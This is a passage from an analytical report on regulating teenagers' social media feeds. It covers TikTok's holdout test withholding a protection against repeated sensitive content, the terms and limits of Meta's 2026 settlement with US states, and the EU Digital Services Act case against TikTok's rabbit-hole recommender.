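| Share of users in the control group | People | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 million | 0.0008 SD |
| 1% | 1.5 million | 0.0023 SD |
| 0.1% | 150,000 | 0.007 SD |
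| 0.01% | 15,000 | 0.023 SD |

If 60% of users open the app on a given day, TikTok would be able to detect a change in that figure as small as about 0.11 percentage points with a 1% group, or 0.04 points with a 10% group. For that extra precision, it kept about 13.5 million more people on the old feed than a 1% group would have required. A survey of well-being would need far fewer people than either group.

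The one good reason for a large control group is to study rare cases, and 1% of users would be enough for that. If one user in a thousand has a feed filled with a single dark theme, a control group of 15,000 would include about 15 such people, too few to learn much from. A 1% group would include 1,500, enough to detect an effect of about 0.07 SD among them.

TikTok's own review recommended a seven-day test with a control group of under 1%. It noted that even 1% would leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the update. Keeping 15 million people on the old feed for a year adds up to about 5.5 billion days of use without the protection, over 400 times the 12.6 million days from keeping 1.8 million people on it for a week. But a week may be too short for a theme to build up in someone's feed, so the shorter test would suit a study of engagement better than a study of harm.

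Asking every user to consent to every small change would be impractical, and American research rules let an ethics board waive consent when a study carries minimal risk and would be impracticable without the waiver. The rules define minimal risk by comparison with daily life, so TikTok could argue that its old feed qualified because it was already part of its users' daily lives. That argument is weaker here than it would be for a change to a button's colour, because TikTok had built the change to reduce a risk and because the rules give children extra protection, normally including a parent's permission. At the least, the company could have told users that it was withholding the protection from some of them and let them leave the control group.

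A former leader on TikTok's trust and safety team, who hadn't known about the test while he worked there, told Bloomberg that it should have excluded minors. He also said it should have left out content such as suicide videos, presumably so that everyone kept the protection against them. But when a test excludes vulnerable people, researchers learn least about those who might benefit most. Medical researchers often deal with this by testing in adults first and including children later under closer supervision. TikTok assigned its control group at random, and the group included at least one 16-year-old.

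**Stopping rules.** In a serious drug trial, an independent committee reviews the results as they come in and ends the trial if one group is doing much worse, as happened in CAST. Doctors can also withdraw individual patients and treat them. TikTok's new version had to recognise sensitive videos to break up clusters of them, so the company could have used the same software to monitor the control group and automatically turn on the protection for anyone whose feed passed a set limit. Chase Nasca's account, where 73% of videos were on sensitive themes, would have passed almost any limit. No published description of the test mentions such a rule.

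Patients in a medical trial accept some risk to find out what helps patients, but the reported outcomes of TikTok's test were daily users and other "core metrics". In their letter, the senators accept that testing for effectiveness is common but object that TikTok was "trying to put the price tag on safety". A company has good reasons to know how a protection affects its business, and lower use isn't always bad news. If people whose feeds had filled with despair watched fewer videos after the change, that might be a success, but it would appear as a loss in the figure for daily users. To tell the difference, TikTok would also need to measure what people saw or how they felt.

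TikTok may have measured those things, since "core metrics" could cover a lot, but it hasn't published any such results. The defence of holdout groups is that they let people learn whether a protection works, but only TikTok could learn that from this test. Regulators and other platforms still can't use it to decide how strict a limit on repeated exposure should be, or whether such a limit helps teenagers.

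## Meta's 2026 settlement with the US states

On 26 August 2026, a federal judge in California approved an agreement between Meta and 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The agreement limits how long, and at what hours, teenagers in those places can use Instagram and Facebook. It ended a trial in its second week, so no jury in that case decided whether the apps had harmed anyone.

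### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

Juries in two other cases had already found against Meta in March. In Los Angeles, a plaintiff identified as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive features and awarded her about $6 million, according to Ortutay (2026).

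The jury found negligence. Under California law, a plaintiff has to show that, more likely than not, a company was careless and its carelessness was a substantial factor in causing her harm. K.G.M. did not have to show that the apps were the only cause of her problems, or that they harm teenagers on average.

The studies described earlier could not have decided her case. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 light users become depressed, and heavy users have a 29% higher risk, as in the Melbourne study. Then 129 of every 1,000 heavy users become depressed. Even if the whole difference is causal, social media accounts for only 29 of those 129 cases, or 22%. For a depressed heavy user picked at random, something else is more likely to be responsible. If heavy use doubles the risk, as the UK study suggested, social media accounts for 50% of cases among heavy users. For the girls in that study, whose risk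 was 2.65 times as high, the share is 62%.

The jury heard evidence about K.G.M.'s life, not about a user picked at random. The calculation also leaves out people whose existing problems social media made worse, and K.G.M. claimed in part that this happened to her. Scientists can fairly object when someone cites the verdict as proof that social media harms teenagers in general, but small average effects don't show that the jury was wrong about her.

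In New Mexico, a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Ortutay reports that the jury concluded that Meta harms children's mental health and safety. But a company can violate the Act with a statement that merely tends to mislead people, so the state could prove violations without measuring anyone's depression, and the 75,000 figure is not a count of injured children.

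On 6 August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to reduce the harm to young people, and limited under-18s' accounts to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day. Courts use such abatement orders against a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. To issue one, a judge must find that the defendant contributed to a continuing problem, again by the civil standard of proof.

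### What the court approved

The states in the California case had sued Meta in October 2023. They alleged that it misled the public about the risks of its apps, used features that induce compulsive use, and collected data from children under 13 without parental consent. Four of the states, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, went to trial first and sought roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to legal scholar Clay Calvert's article *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026).

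Some announcements, including *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), described the agreement as a proposal that needed the court's approval. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed it the same day, and it took effect on 27 August. Massachusetts had sued in its own courts and planned to seek approval there, according to *AG Campbell reaches landmark settlement with Meta* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office).

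The judge signed a consent judgment, a court order whose terms the two sides negotiated. The states can enforce it like any other judgment, but the judge did not decide whose account of the facts was right. Meta denied the allegations, and by its terms the agreement sets no standard of care for places that did not sign it.

The size of the settlement doesn't show how strong the evidence was either. Meta guaranteed the states about $12.2 billion. Leaving aside legal costs and delays, a company that saw a 6% chance of owing $200 billion would lose about as much on average by going to trial as by settling for $12 billion. Meta could therefore have settled while believing that it would probably win. The states avoided the risk of losing and got limits within months instead of after years of appeals.

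The privacy group EPIC points out that the settlement does not directly affect the thousands of lawsuits from individuals and school districts. These lawsuits include the one in which lawyers disclosed Project Mercury.

### Two hours a day

By default, anyone aged 13 to 17 gets a total of two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook. If Meta detects that a teenager has several accounts, those accounts share one allowance. The count leaves out messaging, time in the settings menu and videos at least 22 minutes long. When the time runs out, Meta must not suggest that the teenager switch to messages or a long video. Only a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's can relax the limit, and Meta must ask that parent whether the change should last for the day, a week, 30 days or until someone reverses it.

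Meta must also close the apps to teenagers from midnight to 6 a.m., except for messages and settings. It must mute most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours. It must interrupt teenagers with what the agreement calls a "productive pause" at 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and show them a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use. The pauses were due by late December 2026, and Meta has until late February 2027 to make most of the other changes.

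Research has not identified two hours as the right limit. None of the trials described earlier tested it, and the Melbourne study, which linked more than two hours on a school day to depressive symptoms, counted time on every platform. A girl who spends two hours on Instagram and two on TikTok exceeds the study's threshold but stays within Meta's limit. The New Mexico court chose three hours, although that state's attorney general has called the multistate agreement weaker than what his state won, according to Fortune (2026).

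A limit on two apps may also move teenagers to others. In its announcement, Meta (2026) says that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another". This claim suits Meta's business, but the 2020 election trial supports it, at least for adults. People who left Facebook moved about three quarters of the time they had spent there to other apps, and people who left Instagram moved essentially all of it. If teenagers did the same, an hour less on Facebook would reduce their total time on apps by about 15 minutes.

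The benefit of the night block depends less on reducing teenagers' total time on apps. A teenager who makes up the lost time on another app in the afternoon may still sleep better, but one who switches to TikTok at midnight won't.

### What changes in the feed

Meta must hide the number of likes and reactions from teenagers by default, on their own posts and on everyone else's. A supervising parent can turn the counts back on, although California's announcement calls the change a ban. When Meta earlier tested hiding the counts only on other people's posts, younger users felt no better about their feeds. The settlement also covers teenagers' own posts, so its effect on well-being could be larger. Meta must also disable filters that change a user's face in ways otherwise possible only with cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup.

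Teenagers can now choose a non-personalised feed as their default home feed. The agreement defines such a feed as posts from friends and accounts they follow, in date order. Meta must offer the choice within ten days of identifying a new teenage account and every 90 days after that, unless the teenager turns the reminders off. It may not preselect an answer or make one more prominent than the other. Someone who joins at 13 and leaves the reminders on would get about 20 before turning 18. The reminders should lead more teenagers to switch than a setting they have to find themselves, but those who ignore every reminder keep the personalised feed.

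The agreement lets Meta keep moderating the non-personalised feed when needed for safety, security or legal reasons. Meta could therefore still filter out extreme dieting posts, which would stay in a feed sorted only by date. The non-personalised option applies only to the home feed, so a teenager could still find personalised videos in Instagram's separate Explore and Reels sections if Meta leaves those sections as they are.

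The clause that comes closest to changing the recommender itself covers "Sensitive Aggregate Content", which means posts about nutrition, personal weight and fitness achievements, muscular bodies, non-invasive cosmetic procedures, body parts that people commonly idealise, and personal experience of mental or emotional distress. Meta can leave these posts up because a single one may be harmless, but it has promised to interrupt repeated exposure to them. The agreement describes such measures as already in place on Instagram and requires them on Facebook by late February 2027.

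TikTok tried to address this problem with the change it withheld from 10% of its American users, and the definition fits the problem well. But PPC Land's account of the agreement, which gives figures for many of the other duties, doesn't give any for how many posts count as repeated exposure or how long an interruption must last.

The missing number could make a large difference. Suppose a girl sees 200 posts in her two hours, and 80 of them are about food and bodies. If Meta allowed no more than two such posts in any twenty, she would see 20. If it showed her a full-screen reminder after every ten of them, she would still see all 80, with up to eight reminders. Meta could call either measure an interruption. A strict limit could also hide posts about living with distress that help people who feel the same way.

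| Term | What it acts on | Effect on the ranking formula |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, night block and pauses | Time on the apps | None |
| Muted notifications | Reminders to return | None |
| Hidden like counts | What posts look like | None |
| Banned cosmetic filters | What teenagers can post | None |
| Option to turn off autoplay | How the next video starts | None |
| Non-personalised home feed | Which posts appear, and in what order | Replaces it for those who choose the option |
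| Limits on age-inappropriate posts | Which posts Meta may show | Works as a constraint |
| Interrupting Sensitive Aggregate Content | Runs of similar posts | Could be a constraint, a penalty weight or only a notice |

None of these terms sets a weight on watch time, comments or likes, or governs the targets Meta gives the teams that build the feed. The daily limit gives Meta less reason to hold a teenager's attention once she is close to two hours, but if she averages 45 minutes, Meta can still gain up to 75 more. Because long videos don't count towards the limit, Meta has a new reason to recommend them.

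Jennifer King of Stanford University noted that the agreement also leaves infinite scroll in place (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). In the same article, Meetali Jain, head of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, said the agreement should have addressed the default algorithms that keep children on the platforms instead of relying so heavily on parents. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance was more positive. He expected the option to turn off algorithmic feeds, along with hidden likes and fewer notifications, to help reduce compulsive use and social comparison.

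### If rivals accept the same rules

The limits become stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube are all under equivalent obligations. These could come from their own settlements, a state or federal law, or rules they adopt voluntarily and an independent auditor certifies. All three would also need comparable age checks and at least five years of audits. The condition would extend to a new app if it had at least five million American teenage users who averaged 30 minutes a day or more for four months in a row.

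In this second phase, the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Each app would have a daily limit of one hour, and the limit across Meta's apps would stay at two hours. This would halve the daily allowance of a teenager who uses only Instagram, but one who splits two hours evenly between Instagram and Facebook would keep the full two hours. The time limits would last ten years instead of five.

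Rivals' choices also affect how much Meta pays. Based on PPC Land's reading of the payment schedules, the maximum breaks down as follows.

| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed instalments over ten years | $11.66 billion |
| Instalments that depend on rivals | $5.02 billion |
| Separate privacy claims over data shared with third parties | $0.46 billion |
| States' legal costs | $0.08 billion |
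| Total | About $17.2 billion |

The states announced a maximum of $17.1 billion. Meta's figure of about $18 billion also includes Texas, which settled separately for more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture* reports that the Texas deal has a similar two-hour limit, night mode and hidden likes.

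The $5 billion is released only if the rivals accept the time limits and any of them with annual profits above $10 billion also pays the states at least as much as Meta's conditional share. Calvert estimates that Google and TikTok would each have to pay about $5.3 billion. This gives the states a financial reason to pursue these companies, and Meta a commercial reason to want the states to succeed. One criticism he lists is that the settlement amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation", in which a company uses a lawsuit to shape the rules for its competitors.

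If teenagers move between apps, a limit that covers all of them will do more than a limit on two. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, told Bansal and Hendrix that the clause gives Meta leverage over its competitors but could also lead to something like a national standard for how platforms treat children.

Alabama, which signed the Meta agreement, had a case against TikTok set for trial in September (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc*, 2026). Any settlement of that case would count towards the second phase only if TikTok's obligations were equivalent to Meta's. If Alabama accepted weaker time limits, age checks or oversight from TikTok, it would have to relax Meta's terms to match. This clause may make it much harder for states to settle quickly with a smaller company.

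Calvert also lists the criticism that Meta pays too little for a company of its size. The guaranteed instalments come to $1.17 billion a year. Meta's advertising revenue was $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so it earns that much in less than two days. The limits on teenagers' time may affect its business more than the payments do.

### Age checks, parents and content

Meta has to identify teenagers to apply limits to them. Within a year, it must assess the age of every user in the participating states. A new user whose age it has not assessed after 14 days gets a teenager's account, whatever age they gave. Commercial age-checking methods must not misclassify more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds or 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. Even if a method met this target, up to 30 of every 1,000 younger teenagers could lose the protections.

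EFF (2026), a digital-rights group, objects that the agreement does not limit the opposite mistake, treating adults as teenagers, beyond giving those adults a way to appeal. It argues that age checks threaten everyone's privacy and anonymity, and that the agreement makes Meta collect more information about teenagers when the states should have pressed it to collect less. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office replies to part of this, saying that users will not have to submit government identification or other sensitive information. The agreement requires Meta to delete most age-check data within a "reasonable" time, though EFF notes that it does not define the term.

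EFF's objection to the parental controls is harder to answer. Teenagers who want more than two hours must link their accounts to a parent's. The parent can then see the usernames of their contacts and of everyone who messages them, and takes control of settings such as the non-personalised feed. A gay teenager who finds support online that he can't find at home might have to show his parents whom he talks to. He could keep that private and still send messages if he accepted the default limits, but teenagers with sympathetic parents can get more freedom with much less risk.

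EFF would prefer that teenagers control the time limits themselves. Jain also thinks the agreement relies too much on parents, but she wants the company to redesign its product. The two proposals would lead to quite different feeds. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune that giving families more choices was good, but she shared EFF's concerns about age checks and about limiting what all teenagers can see regardless of their needs.

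EFF accepts that the content rules mostly continue what Meta already does, but worries that state attorneys general can now enforce them. Meta has used its policy on restricted goods to justify removing information about abortion medication, and an attorney general who disagreed with how it applied such a policy could threaten legal action. Calvert also lists the criticism that some of the product changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them. A company can agree to limits that a legislature could not impose, which helps explain why the states could get these through a settlement.

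### Finding out whether the limits work

An independent auditor will check whether Meta carries out the agreement. Meta and a committee of up to six attorneys general had until late October 2026 to choose one. The auditor can see internal documents and raw data, and will report once a year for five years. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it. Otherwise, the auditor's recommendations are not binding.

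The auditor's main task is to review whether Meta has implemented the protections. This is narrower than the role described by Haley Hinkle of the child-safety group Fairplay, who said the auditor would ensure that the protections were "actually effective". The auditor could confirm that every 14-year-old gets a pause after an hour even if nearly all of them tap straight through it. The pauses are a partial exception, because Meta must give the auditor data on how they perform, separately for teenagers who average at least 60 and at least 90 minutes a day. To be presumed compliant, Meta must also assess the pauses and record why it did or didn't change them.

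Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child-safety leader who testified at the trial, wants the company to face "effectiveness obligations" and an independent party to measure the harm young people experience. Meta says it will regularly evaluate how often teenagers have potentially harmful experiences, but it would do this itself. The agreement also prohibits Meta from making false or misleading claims about how well its safety features work, which may discourage it from advertising benefits it hasn't measured. However, the audit doesn't cover such claims, and a state needs the consent of a majority of the committee to take Meta to court over one.

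The auditor must publish a summary of each report, including its recommendations and whether Meta adopted them, but can leave out confidential material. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute complained that the states would apparently have to keep the reports themselves confidential, so parents couldn't judge the data for themselves.

Meta also announced that the agreement would establish an independent research foundation, and that it would share data from consenting users with the foundation. PPC Land found no such foundation in the agreement or the court's judgment, so the states may be unable to enforce the promise. The terms also do not require Meta to repeat a trial like Project Mercury or to publish its internal research. According to EPIC, the states relied heavily on that research in their case. Meta now has an obvious reason to commission fewer internal studies, since it has just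 paid billions of dollars after earlier ones became evidence.

The settlement has no control group, although Calvert calls it "a 10-year experiment". It may also make a control group harder to set up, since a state could argue that withholding a protection from randomly chosen teenagers breaks Meta's promise to provide it.

Florida may offer the best available comparison because it is the only state with neither a settlement nor a court order of this kind against Meta. After the limits begin, researchers could compare changes in teenagers' sleep and well-being in Florida with those in neighbouring Georgia and Alabama. The comparison would capture peer effects, because almost every teenager in a participating state comes under the limits at about the same time. But Florida has its own law on children's accounts, and Meta may decide to make the same changes there. Even if researchers found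 a clear difference, they could not tell whether the time limits, the hidden likes or the interruptions to repeated exposure caused it, because all three begin within a few months of each other.

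## The European Union's case against TikTok's feed

Meta accepted limits on teenagers' use of its apps only after American states had sued it and brought it to trial. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, requires the largest platforms to look for risks in their feeds and reduce them, even if nobody has shown that a feed made anyone ill. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, accused TikTok of breaching it. The accusation concerns what the Commission calls "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps showing someone similar videos on subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image.

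### What the Act requires

Article 28 covers almost every platform that minors can use, except those run by small companies. It requires them to take appropriate and proportionate measures to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. A platform can't avoid this duty by banning under-18s in its terms if it does nothing effective to keep them out, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025).

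Articles 34 and 35 add requirements, but only for services with over 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 34, the companies that run them must assess the "systemic risks" that arise from their services' design, algorithms or use. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Act defines a recommender system broadly enough to include a feed in date order, so a company that dropped engagement-based ranking would still have to assess its feed.

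A risk here means any "actual or foreseeable" negative effect on the things the Act lists, including children's rights, freedom of expression, public health and mental well-being. The company must consider how severe and how likely each effect is, but the Act gives no formula for combining the two.

Suppose a platform has 10 million teenage users in the EU, and 200,000 of them (2%) have feeds full of dieting videos. Its staff think there is a 30% chance that such feeds make eating disorders worse. If they do, they harm one in fifty of these teenagers. On that evidence alone, a teenager with a case like K.G.M.'s would lose, because 30% falls short of "more likely than not". But the expected number of teenagers harmed is 1,200 (200,000 × 0.02 × 0.3), and a company assessing its risks could hardly ignore that.

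Article 35 requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the specific risks it has found, which can include changing the recommender. The company must also consider how these measures affect fundamental rights, so hiding every post about food would be disproportionate even if it worked.

The company writes the assessment and chooses the measures, and an independent auditor checks its compliance every year. To fine the company, the Commission has to show that the assessment or the measures were inadequate. It doesn't have to show that the feed caused anyone's depression, or estimate an average effect on well-being.

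### The 2025 guidelines on minors' feeds

In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on Article 28 of the Digital Services Act. They advise platforms to prioritise what children explicitly say they want to see over behavioural signals such as what they watch, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors* (2025). The guidelines also advise platforms to test their recommenders regularly and let children reset their feeds, according to *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025) by the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation.

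The guidelines allow a platform to use minors' watch time if it has assessed whether doing so is in their best interests, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody's summary, *Protection of minors on online platforms* (2025). In a ranking formula, this means that the weight on a minor's watch time starts at zero and the company needs a reason to raise it, whereas normally the company sets the weight as it likes and critics have to find reasons to lower it. However, the company carries out the assessment itself and could argue that watch time helps it find videos a child enjoys.

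The guidelines also recommend that accounts be private by default, and that autoplay, push notifications, read receipts and "streaks", which reward people for using an app every day, be off unless the child turns them on. 5Rights Foundation adds that platforms may not encourage children to change the protective settings. These defaults could matter more than the tools for controlling a feed, because few people turn on optional protections.

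Following the guidelines is voluntary. The European Commission has committed to using them as a benchmark when it applies Article 28, but a platform that follows all of them may still breach it. The largest platforms may also have to do more under Articles 34 and 35. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

### The finding on rabbit holes

The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024 (PPC Land, *Brussels targets TikTok's scroll trap with landmark DSA case*). In a November 2026 press release (IP/26/2361), it preliminarily concluded that TikTok did not properly assess how its recommender can lead people into rabbit holes, and that TikTok's protections against them are ineffective. Officials said EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping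 users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*).

Investigators looked at trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok", which glorifies being thin, and excluded videos that were illegal or broke TikTok's rules. The case is therefore about repeated exposure rather than failures to remove such videos.

The Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official told journalists that the team hadn't needed the exact algorithm, which is reasonable because investigators can see what a feed shows without knowing the algorithm's weights.

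But 20,000 videos is a small sample of what people watch on TikTok. Chase Nasca, the 16-year-old whose account TikTok reviewed after his death, watched about 540 a day, which adds up to 20,000 in 37 days. Because the figure counts videos rather than people, we can't tell from it how many European teenagers have feeds like these. The Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, which also prevents outside researchers from checking the results.

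The evidence on health is even less direct. A Commission spokesman said rabbit holes could lead to stress, anxiety, low self-esteem and dissatisfaction with one's body, and could worsen existing eating disorders (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*). An analysis of videos can make these effects plausible, especially if psychiatrists recognise the material from their patients, but it can't show how often the effects occur. That would be a serious gap in a claim for damages, but under Article 34 an effect only has to be foreseeable.

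TikTok has tools meant to stop rabbit holes. "Dispersion" spaces out similar videos or replaces some of them, users can refresh their feeds, and a "not interested" button lets them reject a video. The Commission says dispersion doesn't work well enough, refreshing helps only briefly, and the button stops working after a while. According to the press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), this is because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over a user's choice to see less of something.

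### Turning off viewing time

The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to what users explicitly say they want (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). It also wants TikTok to make the controls easier to use and to test its recommender regularly.

The three posts in the first section show what the change could do. With a weight of 0.01 on each second of watching, the diet video came first with a score of 0.52. If that weight falls to zero, its score drops to 0.12, behind the friend's photo at 0.34 and the quarrel at 0.21. Unlike anything in Meta's American settlement, the change would alter the objective function itself, and for everyone who uses the feed.

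Basing the feed only on explicit choices wouldn't end every rabbit hole. If the girl often taps "like" on diet videos, and her predicted chance of liking the next one rises from 0.10 to 0.50, its score goes back up to 0.52 without any contribution from viewing time. The feed would also lose useful information. Currently, someone who swipes past diet videos after a second gives TikTok a reason to show fewer of them without pressing anything. Very few people use buttons like "not interested", so TikTok would learn little about most of its users from explicit choices alone.

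None of the experiments described earlier stopped a teenager's feed from using viewing time to choose videos and then measured the effect on well-being. The benefits of the change the Commission wants are therefore uncertain, but its reason for the change doesn't depend on improving well-being on average. If viewing time overrides the "not interested" button, no longer using viewing time would at least give users the control that the button is supposed to provide.

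The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule. Its effect will depend largely on how "solely" is interpreted. If a company could comply by adding survey answers with a tiny weight, it could leave the feed almost unchanged.

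### Addictive design, TikTok's reply and what happens next

In February 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommender. The Commission says in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that constantly rewarding users with new videos can put them into "autopilot mode". It also says TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

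Night-time use is an obvious thing to examine in a risk assessment, and TikTok has the data. Such use doesn't prove that the app is addictive, since a teenager on TikTok at 2 a.m. may be there because she can't sleep. The Commission based its view on TikTok's internal documents, published research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction.

The Commission also thought TikTok's existing protections were weak. Users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools, and parental controls take time and skill to set up. It wants TikTok to phase out features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt the recommender. In July it also objected that minors can make their accounts public (European Commission, *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act*, 2026).

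TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distorted how the platform works. It said it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see. The Commission accepts that the controls exist but says they don't work for long. TikTok could respond to that by publishing how many similar videos people see in the weeks after they press "not interested".

TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover. According to Ströbele Romero, the Commission says that it would rather reach a solution than impose a fine and that TikTok has cooperated so far. Ströbele Romero also notes that proceedings under the Act have no fixed deadlines. In December 2025 TikTok settled a separate complaint about advertising transparency by making binding commitments.

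The November findings came more than two and a half years after the case began. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), from the German campaign group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, counts five sets of preliminary findings against TikTok and says the company has faced no far-reaching consequences. A duty that doesn't require proof of harm should in principle let a regulator act early. But the Commission hasn't yet ordered any change to the feed's ranking, and a TikTok user who was 14 when the investigation opened is now nearly 17 or older.

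### Test accounts and teenagers' own feeds

Outside researchers can't see TikTok's internal data, but they can create accounts and record what the feed shows them. Amnesty International did this in two studies and found that an account registered as a child's could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some expressing suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour. Amnesty's Lisa Dittmer describes the work in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (2026).

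Test accounts let researchers control what the "user" does. They can set up identical accounts, then have half linger on sad videos and half watch every video for the same length of time. Any consistent difference between the feeds is good evidence that lingering changes what the feed recommends. Researchers could test the "not interested" button in the same way, by pressing it on some accounts and not on others.

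Test accounts can't show how many teenagers behave like them. A real girl might linger on two sad videos, then watch twenty about football and message a friend. A program that always lingers on sad videos tests how the feed responds to an extreme user. That is less of a problem if the purpose is to find a foreseeable danger to vulnerable people, who may well behave that way, but it rules out any estimate of how common the problem is. Test accounts also can't be used to measure effects on mental health. TikTok disputes findings of this kind and points to its content rules and user tools.

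Another method is to ask teenagers to show researchers their own feeds. The University of Bristol's *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time* summarises a study in which 27 people aged 14 to 19 in the UK shared their TikTok and Instagram recommendations during in-depth interviews. The researchers concluded that repeated exposure often mattered more than any single post. Some content that participants first found supportive or enjoyable became a burden when the feed kept showing them more of it.

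The participants often understood how the recommender worked but felt unable to change what it showed them. They said the "not interested" button had limited effect and that upsetting material came back over time. Disagreeing with a comment could bring more similar content, because the system counted the reply as interest. The Commission reached the same conclusion about the button by other means, which makes the finding more credible.

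We can't tell from 27 interviews how widespread these experiences are. Even if the researchers had chosen the participants at random and nine had described the same problem, the true share among teenagers could be anywhere from about 19% to 52%. The study also had no comparison group with a different feed, so it can't show that the feeds caused the distress. The interviews are more useful for deciding what to measure. For instance, they suggest that a classifier that looks only for harmful posts would miss supportive ones that become distressing through repetition.

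### The British codes and the Australian position

Two codes apply to children's feeds in the UK. Under the data protection regulator's code, enforceable since 2021, services should switch off profiling for under-18s by default unless they have a compelling reason to use it and protect children from its harmful effects. The code from Ofcom, the online safety regulator, took effect in July 2025. Under it, platforms with risky recommenders should keep posts that promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds, and make some other harmful posts less prominent. A company that follows Ofcom's measures counts as having met the legal duty they cover, which gives it more certainty than the European guidelines do. But these measures mostly target categories of content, and the University of Bristol researchers want Ofcom to require platforms to assess cumulative exposure and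 show that their protections reduce it.

Australia is best known for its under-16 account limit, but its regulator also has expectations for recommenders. In its May 2026 position paper, the eSafety Commissioner favours a risk-based approach that considers a recommender's overall design, not just particular types of content. Under the government's current expectations, platforms should take reasonable steps to make recommenders safe, such as offering an opt-out or ranking posts partly by how authoritative or diverse they are. eSafety can require companies to report on what they have done and can publish the results. It warns that single solutions are often simplistic, and anticipates a legal duty of care that the government has promised to introduce. That duty would bring Australia closer to the European model, and companies would face the same question of how to know they have done enough.

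### When has a platform done enough?

TikTok's risk report for 2025 shows that a company can go through the steps of an assessment while measuring little. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the report. TikTok accepts that repeated viewing of what it calls "Concentrated Content" can harm well-being even when each video follows the rules. But it groups this risk with excessive use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, and rates the whole group "Medium-High" before protections and "Medium" after them. The rating might therefore not change if rabbit holes became more common while dangerous challenges became rarer.

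The support for the "Medium" rating is weak too. TikTok cites its removals of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion deals with videos that don't break the rules, so these removals don't show whether it works. The report doesn't specify how much repetition dispersion allows. Isola also criticises TikTok for judging its user tools by how many people adopt them rather than by their effects.

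TikTok could fairly object that the Act doesn't name a target either. If dispersion had cut the share of dieting videos in the most affected feeds from 40% to 25%, the Commission could say this wasn't enough, and TikTok couldn't tell whether 15% would be. TikTok might then hide far too much, including videos that help people recover, or add more buttons that look good in a report but that hardly anyone uses. Dittmer says the law also leaves regulators to prove a breach without clear standards, and she wants binding standards that companies must prove they meet.

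The best reply is that legislators would have been guessing if they had written a number into the Act in 2022. Platforms differ, and a company could get around a fixed limit by changing its definitions. Under a rule of two dieting videos in twenty, for example, it could count calorie tips and gym progress as separate themes. The Act requires the company, which has the data, to choose and defend a measure, and regulators can change what they expect as the evidence improves. The *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, published by Poland's communications regulator, UKE, predicts that knowledge will grow as researchers use the Act's rules on access to platform data. But in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's data access for researchers doesn't work properly, so this evidence may be slow to arrive.

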